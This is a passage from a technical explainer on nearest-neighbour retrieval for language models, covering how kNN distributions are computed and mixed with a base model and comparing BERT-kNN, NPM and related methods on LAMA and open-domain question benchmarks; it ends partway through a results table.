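Longer contexts probably make it easier to tell entities apart by their vectors. In one example from Khandelwal and colleagues, a passage about an early New Zealand rugby team and its organiser, Joseph Warbrick, ends "a significant impact on the". Many stored contexts end in similar words, but the closest one by far was about Warbrick and the same team, and it supplied the correct next word, "development". The researchers chose this example to illustrate a success, so it does not show how often the search works this well. A short factual question also gives the model much less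 text to work with.

### When the filter fails

The keyword filter does not help much with commonsense questions. On the commonsense part of LAMA, with questions such as "Ears can ___ sound", the retrieved neighbours alone gave the right answer 4.7% of the time, compared with 15.6% for BERT. Kassner and Schütze suggest that Wikipedia seldom states such facts and that keyword search has trouble finding the relevant articles.

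Questions that describe an entity without naming it are also difficult. "In which city was the author of *Ulysses* born?" does not mention James Joyce, so a keyword search may select the article about the novel, which may not say where he was born. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* used vector search for such questions.

Ambiguous names can make the filter select the wrong article. "Ulysses" is also the Latin name of Odysseus, and "Apple" may refer to a company or a fruit. BERT-kNN cannot recover from a wrong choice, because its vector search covers only the selected articles. Yamada and colleagues avoided this in their retriever by keeping every entity that a name could refer to, which worked at least as well as using a tool to pick one.

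Differences in wording cause similar failures. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in their smallest test with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and one leading vector model's fell by 39%. A search for whole words would also miss "Oklahoma City" if the question said "OKC".

A system can reduce these failures by running both searches over the whole collection and combining their scores. On the entity questions from Sciavolino and colleagues, *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) reports 56.6% for DPR, 70.8% for BM25 and 73.3% for the two combined.

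## How the two predictions are combined

The search returns k neighbours, each with a distance and a value. The program turns the distances into a probability distribution over tokens, called the kNN distribution, and averages it with the base model's distribution.

### From distances to probabilities

A closer neighbour gets more weight, and neighbours with the same value add their weights together. The probability of a token y is:

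p_kNN(y) = Σ_{i: vᵢ = y} exp(−dᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T)

where dᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour, vᵢ is its value, and T is the temperature. The upper sum covers only the neighbours whose value is y, and the lower sum covers all k. Tokens that no neighbour has as its value get a probability of zero.

Suppose a search for "Einstein was born in ___" returns three neighbours, and T is 6:

| Value | Distance | exp(−d/6) | Weight |
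|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 6 | 0.368 | 0.43 |
| Ulm | 8 | 0.264 | 0.31 |
| Ulm | 9 | 0.223 | 0.26 |

"Munich" has the closest neighbour, but "Ulm" gets the higher probability, 0.31 + 0.26 = 0.57. A lower temperature gives the closest neighbour more influence. At T = 2, "Munich" would get the higher probability, 0.63.

Only the differences between distances affect the weights. Distances of 106, 108 and 109 would give the same weights as 6, 8 and 9, even though none of the first three neighbours is close to the question. The kNN distribution can therefore put most of its probability on one token even when the search has found nothing relevant.

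BERT-kNN uses ordinary distances with a temperature of 6. On WikiText-103, kNN-LM uses squared distances and no temperature, which is the same as a temperature of 1. Squaring makes the weights much more uneven. In the example above, the squared distances are 36, 64 and 81, and "Munich" would get practically all the weight.

In some of the examples that Khandelwal and colleagues published, a single neighbour had nearly all the weight. In the passage about Joseph Warbrick's rugby team, one neighbour had a weight of 0.998. In another passage, which ends "as Micaela in Bizet's", the closest neighbour with the value "Carmen" had a weight of 0.356, and the weights of all the neighbours with that value added up to 0.624. The base model alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167.

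The best temperature depends on the other settings. Xu and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 happened to be nearly ideal for the original kNN-LM, but that tuning it improved perplexity by as much as 3.7% in some other configurations. Shi, Michael and colleagues (2022) applied kNN-LM to classification tasks in *kNN-Prompt*. They found that a temperature of 1 worked best with fewer than 256 neighbours, and they chose a temperature of 3 for 1,024 neighbours.

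### Mixing in the base model's prediction

The final probability of each token is a weighted average:

p(y) = λ·p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ)·p_LM(y)

where p_LM is the base model's distribution and λ, the interpolation weight, is a number between 0 and 1.

To continue the example, suppose the base model gives "Berlin" 0.20, "Munich" 0.10 and "Ulm" 0.08. With λ = 0.3, "Ulm" gets 0.3 × 0.57 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.23. "Munich" gets 0.20 and "Berlin" 0.14, so "Ulm" moves from third to first.

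BERT-kNN uses λ = 0.3. Kassner and Schütze published four examples of its predictions, and the table shows the leading tokens in each, with the answer that LAMA expects in brackets:

| Question | BERT | Neighbours | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Gefors was born in ___ (Stockholm) | Oslo 0.22, Copenhagen 0.18 | Stockholm 1.00 | Stockholm 0.36, Oslo 0.15 |
| Regiomontanus works in the field of ___ (mathematics) | medicine 0.09, law 0.05 | astronomy 0.63, mathematics 0.36 | astronomy 0.20, mathematics 0.13 |
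| Ears can ___ sound (hear) | hear 0.28, detect 0.06 | detect 0.77, hear 0.14 | detect 0.27, hear 0.24 |
| Tesla was in favour of the ___ current type (AC) | electric 0.28, alternating 0.18 | alternating 0.87, direct 0.12 | alternating 0.39 |

For Gefors, the neighbours contribute 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.30 to "Stockholm". The published total of 0.36 implies that BERT's own probability for it was a little under 0.09, which would put it just behind BERT's top three predictions. "Oslo" gets nothing from the neighbours, so its probability falls from 0.22 to 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.15.

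Regiomontanus was a fifteenth-century astronomer and mathematician, so "astronomy" is also correct, but LAMA accepts only "mathematics". Retrieval moved both fields ahead of "medicine", but the result is still an error under P@1.

Retrieval made the answer about ears worse by LAMA's standard. The table's figures for this mixture come from applying the formula to the two distributions. The published version gives 0.27 for "hear" and 0.23 for "detect", which suggests that the two labels were accidentally swapped.

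### When retrieval can change the top answer

Suppose the base model ranks a wrong token a above the right token b. The mixture ranks b higher only if:

λ·p_kNN(b) + (1 − λ)·p_LM(b) > λ·p_kNN(a) + (1 − λ)·p_LM(a)

Rearranging gives a condition on the base model's lead:

p_LM(a) − p_LM(b) < [λ / (1 − λ)] × [p_kNN(b) − p_kNN(a)]

The last bracket reaches its maximum of 1 when every neighbour has the value b. The neighbours therefore cannot overturn a lead larger than λ/(1 − λ), which is about 0.43 at λ = 0.3.

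In the Gefors example, "Oslo" led "Stockholm" by about 0.13, so any λ above roughly 0.12 would have been enough to put "Stockholm" first. The Volvo B58 question from Gekhman and colleagues is much harder to correct, because Gemma 2 9B put "BMW" ahead of "Volvo" by 0.749. If both answers were single tokens, λ would have to exceed 0.43 even if every neighbour's stored token were "Volvo".

The same limit protects correct answers from bad neighbours. At λ = 0.3, retrieval cannot displace a correct answer that leads by more than 0.43 in the language model's probabilities. "Hear" led "detect" by 0.22 in the model's probabilities, but "detect" led by 0.63 among the neighbours. A lead of 0.63 among the neighbours outweighs any model lead below 0.43 × 0.63 = 0.27, so "detect" ranked above "hear" in the combined prediction.

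### The cost of missing the right token

If no neighbour has the right token as its value, p_kNN is zero for that token and the mixture gives it a probability of (1 − λ)·p_LM. Its log loss, −log p, rises by −log(1 − λ). This is the most retrieval can add to the loss on one token, because p_kNN cannot be negative.

| λ | Largest lead that neighbours can overturn | Largest added log loss |
|---|---|---|
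| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | any | 0.69 |
| 0.65 | any | 1.05 |

Without the base model, the loss would be infinite if the correct next token were missing from the retrieved neighbours even once. Xu and colleagues report infinite perplexity in every version they tested using only the neighbours' predictions.

A successful retrieval can lower the log loss much more than a failed one raises it. In the rugby passage, the base model gave the correct word a probability of 0.124, and the neighbours gave it 0.998. At λ = 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.34, which lowers the log loss by 1.02. That is enough to offset three complete misses, where the neighbours give the correct word zero probability. This helps explain how retrieval can lower average perplexity even if it often fails to find the right token.

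### Choosing λ

Developers usually pick λ by trying several values on held-out text or questions. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 was best when the base model, the datastore and the test text all came from WikiText-103. For a model trained on Wikipedia, given a datastore of books and tested on other books, the best value was 0.65. Perplexity fell from 34.84 to 20.47, compared with 11.89 for a model trained on books. The Wikipedia model predicted books so poorly that relying heavily on the neighbours improved its predictions overall, even though a miss did more harm.

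The best λ also rises with the size of the datastore and the number of neighbours. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* that the best λ was 0.05 with one neighbour, 0.15 with 8 and 0.25 with 64.

A λ chosen for running text may be too low for factual questions, because the base model may predict many ordinary tokens well without the neighbours. The best λ also differs between kinds of question. Kassner and Schütze chose λ = 0.3 using 610 questions, half of them about common sense. On questions about birth dates, birthplaces and places of death, the neighbours alone scored 51.1% and the mixture 48.6%, which suggests that a higher λ would have been better. On commonsense questions, the mixture scored 11.6%, 4 points below BERT alone, so a lower λ would have been better.

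Any fixed λ is a compromise between tokens for which the neighbours are right and tokens for which they are not. Xu and colleagues estimated how much this compromise raises perplexity by choosing, for each token, whichever of the two distributions gave the correct token more probability. Perplexity was 14.2 with this choice, compared with 19.2 for the best fixed λ and 21.8 for the base model. A working system can't choose this way because it doesn't know the correct token in advance, but the gap shows that there is a lot to gain from better estimates of when to trust the neighbours.

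### Weights that depend on retrieval quality

One way to estimate this is to look at how close the nearest neighbour is, which the softmax ignores. Drozdov and colleagues found that kNN-LM improved predictions most when the closest stored context was very similar to the query. They used this to set λ separately for each token:

1. Run the searches for the validation text and sort the queries by their similarity to the nearest neighbour.
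2. Divide the queries into 32 groups of equal size.
3. For each group, try values of λ from 0.05 to 0.95 and keep the best.
4. For each new query, measure the similarity of its nearest neighbour and use the λ of the matching group.

The program can save the search results and reuse them for every value of λ, so step 3 took less than five minutes. The table shows perplexity on the test text of WikiText-103 and of PG-19, a collection of books:

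| | WikiText-103 | PG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.65 | 50.95 |
| Fixed λ | 16.12 | 43.93 |
| λ set by similarity | 15.50 | 43.58 |

Varying λ with similarity improves perplexity over a fixed λ by nearly 4% on WikiText-103 and under 1% on the books. Measuring similarity by shared words, with TF-IDF, worked almost as well on WikiText-103, giving a perplexity of 15.54.

They also considered whether λ could depend on the type of word. Retrieval helped with every part of speech, so no type was an obvious one to exclude. It helped most with those the base model predicted worst, such as adjectives, nouns and proper names.

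Much of kNN-LM's improvement on WikiText-103 came from passages nearly identical to the test text. When Drozdov and colleagues removed stored text that shared a sequence of eight or more words with the test text, perplexity with a fixed λ rose from 16.12 to 18.05, eliminating about three quarters of the gain over the base model. On PG-19, the same step eliminated only about 15% of the gain. They deleted a window of 200 tokens around each match, so some of the lost gain may have come from useful text nearby.

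Finding a near-copy of a sentence is a good way to recall a fact. But a short question like "Hans Gefors was born in" has only five words, so it cannot share an eight-word sequence with the datastore. The perplexity gains on WikiText-103 are therefore weak evidence about how well retrieval answers such questions.

Other methods calculate λ directly from the distances. *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2023) uses a rule that needs no training:

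λ = max(0, 1 − d₀/T)

where d₀ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and T is the temperature. With T = 10, a neighbour at distance 2 gives λ = 0.8, and one at distance 10 or more switches retrieval off.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, introduced NEST, which compares the nearest neighbour with the farthest one retrieved. If r is the smallest squared distance divided by the largest, the neighbours' share for Wikipedia-based tasks is:

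λ = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − 0.3)/0.1))

The neighbours get 73% of the weight in the combined prediction when the nearest one stands out (r = 0.2), and 12% when r = 0.5. With Llama-2-Chat 7B, replacing a fixed λ of 0.3 with this rule raised the share of Natural Questions outputs that contained a correct answer from 40.8% to 44.4% on validation data. Both versions searched the same kind of preselected passages, so the comparison isolates the change in λ fairly well.

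A small trained network can also set λ. *kNN-Adapter* (2023) describes networks that take the neighbours and the base model's probabilities as input and produce either a single λ or one for each token in the vocabulary. If a network predicts λ before the search, the system can save time by skipping searches that are unlikely to help.

Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, worked out when an ideal system should switch from the model to the neighbours. It should do so when:

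ℓ_kNN + ζ(1 − w) < ℓ_LM

where ℓ_kNN and ℓ_LM are the expected log losses of the two distributions, ζ sets the strength of a penalty, and w is the average of exp(−d²) over the neighbours. When the neighbours are close, w is near 1 and the penalty almost disappears. The expected losses depend on the true probabilities, which a real system would have to estimate.

One test of the idea used images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier in place of a language model. The classifier was deliberately trained with 30% of its labels replaced by random ones, so the test favoured retrieval. The classifier alone was 93.3% accurate, the neighbours alone 94.4%, and the combination 95.4%.

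Their analysis also identifies a weakness of any rule based on distance. The neighbours can be very close to the query but have labels that are wrong for it, and w still stays high. A similar error can occur on factual questions when the closest stored sentences are about the wrong person.

### Answers of several tokens

A left-to-right model runs a new search for each token it produces. To answer "the Chrysler Building", it searches once for the first token, adds that token to the text, and searches again with the new query vector. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. At λ = 0.3, if none of the neighbours has the right token at three of the steps, the answer's probability falls to 0.7³, or 34%, of what the base model would give it.

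Retrieval may not need to succeed at every step, since Sok and colleagues found that a model could often finish the answer once it had the first correct token.

A wrong token becomes part of the text used in every later search. The neighbours can also come from a different source at each step, so the program might take a first name from one person's article and a surname from another's. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that mixing in neighbours lowered perplexity but could make longer generated text worse.

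NEST reduces this problem by copying several tokens from one passage. If the neighbours' share is at least half, it takes the chosen token and up to 63 tokens that follow it in the passage. It then checks the copied tokens in order and cuts the passage off at the first one whose probability under the mixture is too low. The check is lenient. With the 7-billion-parameter model, a token passes if its probability is more than 1/4,000 of the most likely token's.

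In the same validation tests, copying alone raised the Natural Questions score only from 44.4% to 44.6%, and adding the check brought it to 45.4%. The check had a larger effect on generated biographies, where it accounted for the entire rise in a factual accuracy score from 41.6 to 46.8. This may be because longer answers give a program more opportunities to combine fragments that do not belong together.

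### Answers that the neighbours do not contain

Some tasks require a choice from a fixed list of labels. To classify a film review, for example, a program can add "It was" to the end and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" as the next word. If neither word is among the neighbours' values, the mixture multiplies the language model's probability for each by 1 − λ, so retrieval has no effect on the choice.

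Shi and colleagues found that a label had a kNN probability above zero only 45.8% of the time, even with 1,024 neighbours. Their method, kNN-Prompt, therefore counts related words towards each label, a technique they call fuzzy verbalisers. It adds the five words with the most similar word vectors and any synonyms listed in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. For instance, "awful" and "hideous" count towards "terrible". These additions raised the figure to 78%.

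In one example, the model had to name the topic of a news item that began "Too few games could set back PSP launch". GPT-2 large chose "sports", presumably because of the word "games". The retrieved neighbours were contexts about video games and Sony, with values such as "software" and "hardware", and they indicated the correct label, "technology".

The table shows GPT-2 large's average accuracy on nine classification tasks. Calibration divides each word's probability by its probability after a generic phrase such as "It was", to correct for words that are likely in any context.

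| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 56.2% | 56.6% |
| Fuzzy verbalisers | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Calibration | 65.0% | 64.2% |
| Both | 67.1% | 69.6% |

The full method improved on the base model by 13.4 points, but 10.9 came from fuzzy verbalisers and calibration, which also work without a datastore. Retrieval added the remaining 2.5, but it added almost nothing with the original labels alone, so the fuzzy verbalisers' related words seem necessary for using the neighbours well.

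Adding up the probabilities of related words is riskier for factual questions. It would help with synonyms, as in the question about Tesla, where LAMA's answer is "AC" and BERT-kNN's answer, "alternating", counts as wrong. But the words with vectors most similar to "Stockholm" probably include "Oslo" and "Copenhagen", so the right answer would be merged with wrong ones.

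## Results on fill-in-the-blank questions

The main test of nearest-neighbour retrieval on factual questions is the 2020 experiment by Kassner and Schütze. They used BERT-base without further training. The model has about 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They built the datastore from a December 2016 copy of English Wikipedia.

Their headline scores cover two parts of LAMA. TREx has about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, in 41 types of relation such as capitals and employers. GoogleRE has about 5,500 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. The table shows the average P@1 in per cent:

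| | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 27.7 | 20.6 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| ERNIE | 30.4 | 24.7 |
| KnowBert | 31.7 | 24.6 |
| E-BERT | 36.2 | 31.1 |
| BERT-kNN | 39.4 | 34.8 |

ERNIE, KnowBert and E-BERT are versions of BERT with added information about named entities. ERNIE and KnowBert needed compute-intensive extra pretraining. E-BERT avoids this by converting existing vectors for Wikipedia entities into the form of BERT's word vectors and feeding them in with the question (*E-BERT*, 2019).

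BERT-kNN scored 11.7 points higher than BERT-base on LAMA. It scored 14.2 points higher on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that can be guessed from a name, so such guessing does not explain the improvement.

### Results by type of question

The gains varied widely between sets of questions:

| Questions | Number | BERT-base | Neighbours alone | BERT-kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleRE | 5,527 | 9.8 | 51.1 | 48.6 |
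| TREx | 34,039 | 29.1 | 34.4 | 38.7 |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 11,153 | 15.6 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| SQuAD | 305 | 14.1 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| Facts from 2020 pages | 34,637 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 27.1 |

The SQuAD questions come from a reading-comprehension test, and people reworded them by hand to include a blank. For the last row, Kassner and Schütze collected facts from Wikipedia pages created between January and May 2020 and added those pages to the datastore.

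GoogleRE had by far the largest gain, but it contributes only 3 of the 44 relation types in the headline average. It accounts for about 2.6 points of that average's 11.7-point gain, and TREx accounts for the rest. On the same average, the neighbours alone would score about 35.5%, slightly below E-BERT, so BERT-kNN ranks first only when it combines the neighbours' predictions with BERT's.

Mixing BERT's predictions with the neighbours' worked best on TREx and on the facts from 2020 pages, where BERT-kNN beat both BERT and the neighbours alone. On GoogleRE, BERT-kNN scored 2.5 points lower than the neighbours alone. BERT was seldom right about these facts, so its 70% weight in the combined prediction mostly favoured wrong answers. The 0.6-point drop on SQuAD amounts to about two questions, too few to show that mixing does harm there.

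BERT came out in 2018, so its training data cannot include pages from 2020. The data may contain some of the same facts, since a new page can be about a historical figure, but most of BERT's correct answers on this set were probably guesses. Adding its prediction still raised the neighbours' score by 5.6 points, compared with 4.3 on TREx. BERT can apparently improve the result without having learned the fact, probably by giving more weight to the right kind of word among the neighbours.

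This fits Kassner and Schütze's view that BERT supplies the category and the neighbours supply the right member. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) give more systematic evidence about what BERT contributes in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*. They put ten example facts of the same type before each TREx question and made sure that none gave away the answer. BERT-large's P@1 rose from 30.4% to 36.2%.

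The examples raised the correct answer's rank among words in its category, such as other cities, for 33% of questions, lowered it for 31% and left it unchanged for 35%. They helped BERT find the category but hardly helped it choose within that category. A datastore can help with that choice because it contains text about the particular subject.

BERT sometimes gives the wrong category of answer, partly because of how LAMA's templates are worded. The template for citizenship is "X is ___ citizen", but the correct answer in LAMA is the name of a country. BERT-large got none of these questions right, presumably because an adjective fits the blank better. For Jens Evensen, a Norwegian, BERT-base answered "Danish", while the correct answer in LAMA was "Norway".

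### What the scores leave uncertain

The database questions gave retrieval a considerable advantage because the search could go straight to the subject's own article, and a biography usually states where and when the person was born. The experiment shows that BERT's vectors can often pick out the right word on a page about the subject. It is much weaker evidence that they can find a fact in a large collection, especially since BERT-kNN scored below BERT alone when it searched the whole datastore.

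The SQuAD result is not an independent test, because Kassner and Schütze used the same SQuAD questions to choose their settings. They chose from 840 possible combinations using 610 questions, half from SQuAD and half testing commonsense knowledge. They later removed the commonsense questions from the test set but kept the SQuAD ones. They did not use TREx or GoogleRE for this tuning.

LAMA's restriction to single-token answers excludes most full names and many place names. It also favours well-known answers, because common words are more likely to be single tokens.

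The answers in LAMA are also unevenly distributed. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report that always giving the most common answer for each type of relation would score 22.0% on TREx. On LAMA-UHN it would score 23.8%, slightly more than the 21.8% they measured for BERT-base. A model can therefore still score well by giving common answers even after helpful names are removed from a test.

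Cao and colleagues measured how much BERT benefits from guessing common answers by building a test with the same types of relation as TREx, but with each answer correct equally often. BERT-large's score fell from 30.4% on TREx to 16.5% on the new test. Its five most frequent predictions for each relation still made up 52% of its answers, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions. BERT-kNN takes most of its prediction from BERT, so some of its TREx score probably also comes from guessing common answers. A balanced test would show more clearly how much the neighbours contribute.

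### Better wording as an alternative

Rewording the question can also close some of the gap that BERT-kNN closes on LAMA. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched automatically for better templates and raised LAMA accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%.

Zhong and colleagues replaced the words of each template with vectors that need not correspond to real words. They tuned these vectors on up to 1,000 known facts per relation, none of them in the test, and left BERT's weights unchanged. Without any stored text, BERT-base's score on TREx rose from 31.1% to 48.6%, compared with 38.7% for BERT-kNN.

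Part of this improvement came from learning which answers are common. When Zhong and colleagues trained templates for a copy of BERT with random weights, which knows no facts, it still got some questions right, mostly by giving the most common answer. They therefore divided TREx into about 10,500 easy facts, which simple models could predict from the training facts, and 23,500 hard ones:

| | Easy facts | Hard facts |
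|---|---|---|
| LAMA's templates | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Trained templates | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The 8.7-point gain on hard facts is a better estimate of how much the trained templates improved BERT's recall, though some of those facts may still be predictable in subtler ways. This gain is close to the 9.6 points that the neighbours added on all of TREx. Unlike a datastore, a better template cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

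### Reading the text instead

A program that has found a relevant article can also give its text to the model. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested this on LAMA in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, using BERT-large, again without further training. For each question, they took the top paragraph from a TF-IDF search of Wikipedia, put it in BERT's input with the question and had BERT fill in the blank. They used the search software from DrQA, an earlier question-answering system, as Kassner and Schütze did for their keyword filter.

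The table compares the two methods. The averages in the last row cover TREx and GoogleRE, and those for BERT-large are calculated from the scores above them.

| | BERT-large | BERT-large with paragraph | BERT-base | BERT-kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleRE | 10.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 | 48.6 |
| TREx | 32.3 | 43.1 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | 34.3 | 14.1 | 24.9 |
| Average by relation | 30.8 | 42.9 | 27.7 | 39.4 |

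Reading gave the higher average, and its gain over its base model (12.1 points) was about the same as the gain from adding neighbours (11.7 points). Kassner and Schütze described BERT-kNN as the new state of the art on LAMA. They mentioned the reading experiment as concurrent work but did not compare scores.

The comparison is only rough, for several reasons:

- BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base.
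- Petroni and colleagues had BERT choose from a smaller vocabulary, which leaves fewer wrong answers to compete with the right one. As *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) explains, LAMA originally ranked answers within a fixed list of candidates. The effect seems small, because Kassner and Schütze measured 30.6% for BERT-large on the same average.
- BERT-kNN could search up to three whole articles, while the reading model saw one paragraph. This may explain why BERT-kNN did better on GoogleRE, since a single paragraph can easily leave out a place of death.

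Neither paper tested both methods with the same model and the same text, as a fair comparison would require. The results still suggest that reading text works at least as well as nearest-neighbour retrieval on fill-in-the-blank questions, and it needs no datastore of vectors.

Scores depended heavily on the quality of the retrieved text. When Petroni and colleagues supplied the Wikipedia passage that LAMA lists for each fact, scores rose to 78.0% on GoogleRE and 62.6% on TREx. When Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment on TREx with retrieved paragraphs, only 45% of the paragraphs contained the answer. BERT-large's score rose from 34.8% to 64.1% on questions whose paragraph contained the answer and fell from 25.4% to 23.3% on the rest.

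A paragraph can help a model answer a question even if it doesn't contain the answer. In the experiment by Petroni and colleagues, 3.2% of TREx questions went from wrong to right with such a paragraph. One question was about the position of the footballer Giacomo Tedesco. The paragraph mentioned only that he and his brothers played football, and BERT changed its answer from "center" to the correct "midfielder". By contrast, neighbours can raise the probability only of words that occur in the stored text.

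BERT was also good at ignoring irrelevant text. Petroni and colleagues gave it paragraphs about a different subject that contained a plausible wrong answer, and its average score fell by only 0.5 points. But when they joined the paragraph and the question without marking them as separate segments, the score fell by 12.4 points.

They suggest that the reason is BERT's training, which included judging whether one piece of text follows another. BERT classed about 90% of the retrieved paragraphs as belonging with the question, but only 10–14% of the misleading ones. BERT-kNN has no comparable check, so its neighbours get 30% of the weight in the final prediction however irrelevant they are.

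In *LM-CORE*, Kaur, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) trained BERT-base to read up to eight database facts about the entities in a question. With facts from Wikidata, the model's score on TREx rose from 30.8% to 55.3%. This gain overstates how much reading retrieved facts helps in general, because TREx questions come from Wikidata, so the database contained many of the answers almost word for word. On questions about birth dates, the same model scored 0.7% with Wikidata facts, while a version using another database, YAGO, scored 64.4%.

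The database facts were of little use on the commonsense questions, but the Wikidata model still scored 16.2%, compared with 15.9% for BERT alone. Mixing in neighbours had lowered BERT's score on these questions by 4 points. A model trained to use retrieved facts is apparently less affected by unhelpful ones than a model that mixes them in with a fixed interpolation weight.

### Answering only from stored text

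Min, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling*, instead removed the base model's prediction. Their model, NPM, has no output vocabulary and fills every blank with a phrase from its stored text, as if the interpolation weight were 1.

NPM stores a vector for each token of the text, computed with the token visible rather than masked. To fill a blank, it works as follows:

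1. It computes two query vectors, one for the start of the missing phrase and one for the end.
2. It searches for the stored tokens most similar to each query vector.
3. It forms candidate phrases that begin or end at those tokens.
4. It scores each phrase by adding up all its occurrences among the candidates, and gives the phrase with the highest score.

The score of a phrase v is:

score(v) = Σ [exp(s(q₁, cᵢ)) + exp(s(q₂, cⱼ))]

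where the sum runs over the occurrences of v, each from token i to token j. q₁ and q₂ are the query vectors for the start and the end, cᵢ and cⱼ are the stored vectors, and s is the dot product of two vectors divided by the square root of their length.

The answer is a phrase, so it can have any number of tokens. For "Hagios Demetrios is located in ___", NPM gives "Thessaloniki", which is four tokens in its vocabulary. It takes the word from the phrase "the patron saint of Thessaloniki", which describes Saint Demetrius in a passage about the church.

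Unlike BERT-kNN, NPM requires training. Min and colleagues started from RoBERTa-large, a 354-million-parameter model similar to BERT, and trained it on 13 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. They masked phrases that also appeared elsewhere in the same batch of text, such as "the Seattle Seahawks". Training moved the query vectors for the blank closer to the vectors of the same phrase in the other passages, and further from those of other tokens.

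The test used a datastore of 810 million tokens of Wikipedia, narrowed to three passages per question by a keyword search, following Kassner and Schütze. When the other models in the table had access to text, they read up to five passages from a keyword search. Scores are the percentage of exact matches.

| | Parameters | TREx | GoogleRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 25.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 with passages | 175 billion | 32.0 | 11.4 |
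| T5 with passages | 3 billion | 21.6 | 18.5 |
| NPM | 354 million | 34.5 | 27.9 |

These figures are not comparable with those for BERT-kNN, because Min and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by answer length and weighted the groups equally. Long answers therefore count for much more than in the usual LAMA score.

NPM's lead over GPT-3, which had about 500 times as many parameters, is impressive but probably exaggerated. GPT-3 received no examples of the task, and a correct answer in the wrong form counted as an error. Adding passages lowered its score on Natural Questions from 11.4% to 6.4%, which suggests that this way of asking worked poorly for GPT-3. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 without passages outscored NPM, 49.0% to 32.2%. On KAMEL, a broader set of database facts that includes numbers and longer answers, T5 with passages scored slightly higher than NPM, 16.2% to 15.6%.

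NPM still needed a keyword filter even though its vectors were trained for retrieval. Without the filter, its score on TREx fell from 34.5% to 16.1%. Min and colleagues suggest that keywords and vectors capture different information, and that searching a few passages exactly is more accurate than searching the whole collection approximately. NPM also did better as the stored text grew from 41 million to 810 million tokens.

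Having no fixed vocabulary helped NPM most with unusual words. In one test covering 15 languages, models had to complete sentences such as "The Korean translation of Banpo Bridge is: ___". NPM got 52.4% right despite being trained on English. OPT, an English model with 13 billion parameters, got 24.6% when given passages to read. A multilingual model about 11 times the size of NPM got 56.6%.

### Later hybrids

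In *Reasoning Through Memorization*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2022) applied BERT-kNN's combination of masked prediction and neighbours to knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked entities. They trained BERT to predict the missing entity in a fact, and gave each entity its own token so that BERT could predict entities with long names. The datastore contained entity descriptions and the facts from the training set.

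Adding the neighbours raised the share of correct first answers from 39.9% to 52.5% on WN18RR, which covers relations between English words. On FB15k-237, which covers people, films and places, the share rose only from 26.9% to 28.0%. The datastore did not contain the missing facts, so the model had to infer them. For example, it could use Plato's nationality to work out where he lived. The small gain on FB15k-237 is therefore weak evidence about recall, where the datastore usually contains the answer.

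In *Decoupling Knowledge from Memorization*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) used a datastore of labelled examples to classify text. Their system retrieved neighbours during both training and testing, and added them to the model's input. With 16 examples per class, removing the final mixing step lowered scores on five tasks by 0.7 to 2.5 points, while removing the neighbours' role in training lowered them by 1.7 to 4.2 points. These tasks do not test factual recall, but the results show that neighbours can be useful for more than adjusting the final prediction.

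More recent work has applied retrieval to masked diffusion models, which generate text by starting with many blanks and filling them in over several steps. The method in *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) puts the retrieved documents in the model's input, as Petroni and colleagues did with BERT.

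## Results on open-domain questions with larger models

BERT-kNN's large gains came on fill-in-the-blank questions with one-word answers. Tests on models with 7 billion or more parameters mostly use ordinary questions, for which the model has to write the whole answer. In these tests, nearest-neighbour retrieval has usually changed accuracy by less than 2 points unless a passage search first narrowed the text to be retrieved from.

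Geng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which have more than 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base. They used their mixed datastore of 610 million tokens and chose the λ, number of neighbours and temperature that gave the lowest perplexity. They kept those settings for every set of questions, with λ at 0.2 for Llama-2-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B.

They scored written answers by token F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

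F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's words that are in the listed answer, and R is the share of the listed answer's words that the model produced. Suppose the listed answer is "American Boeing B-17 Flying Fortress" and the model writes "The B-17 Flying Fortress". Ignoring "the", all three of its words are right, but it has only three of the five, so F1 is 0.75. Exact match would give it 0.

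The table shows F1 in per cent, and perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, model alone | 10.63 | 9.70 | 9.72 |
| Perplexity, with neighbours | 9.74 | 9.32 | 9.29 |
| Natural Questions, model alone | 23.18 | 23.64 | 20.63 |
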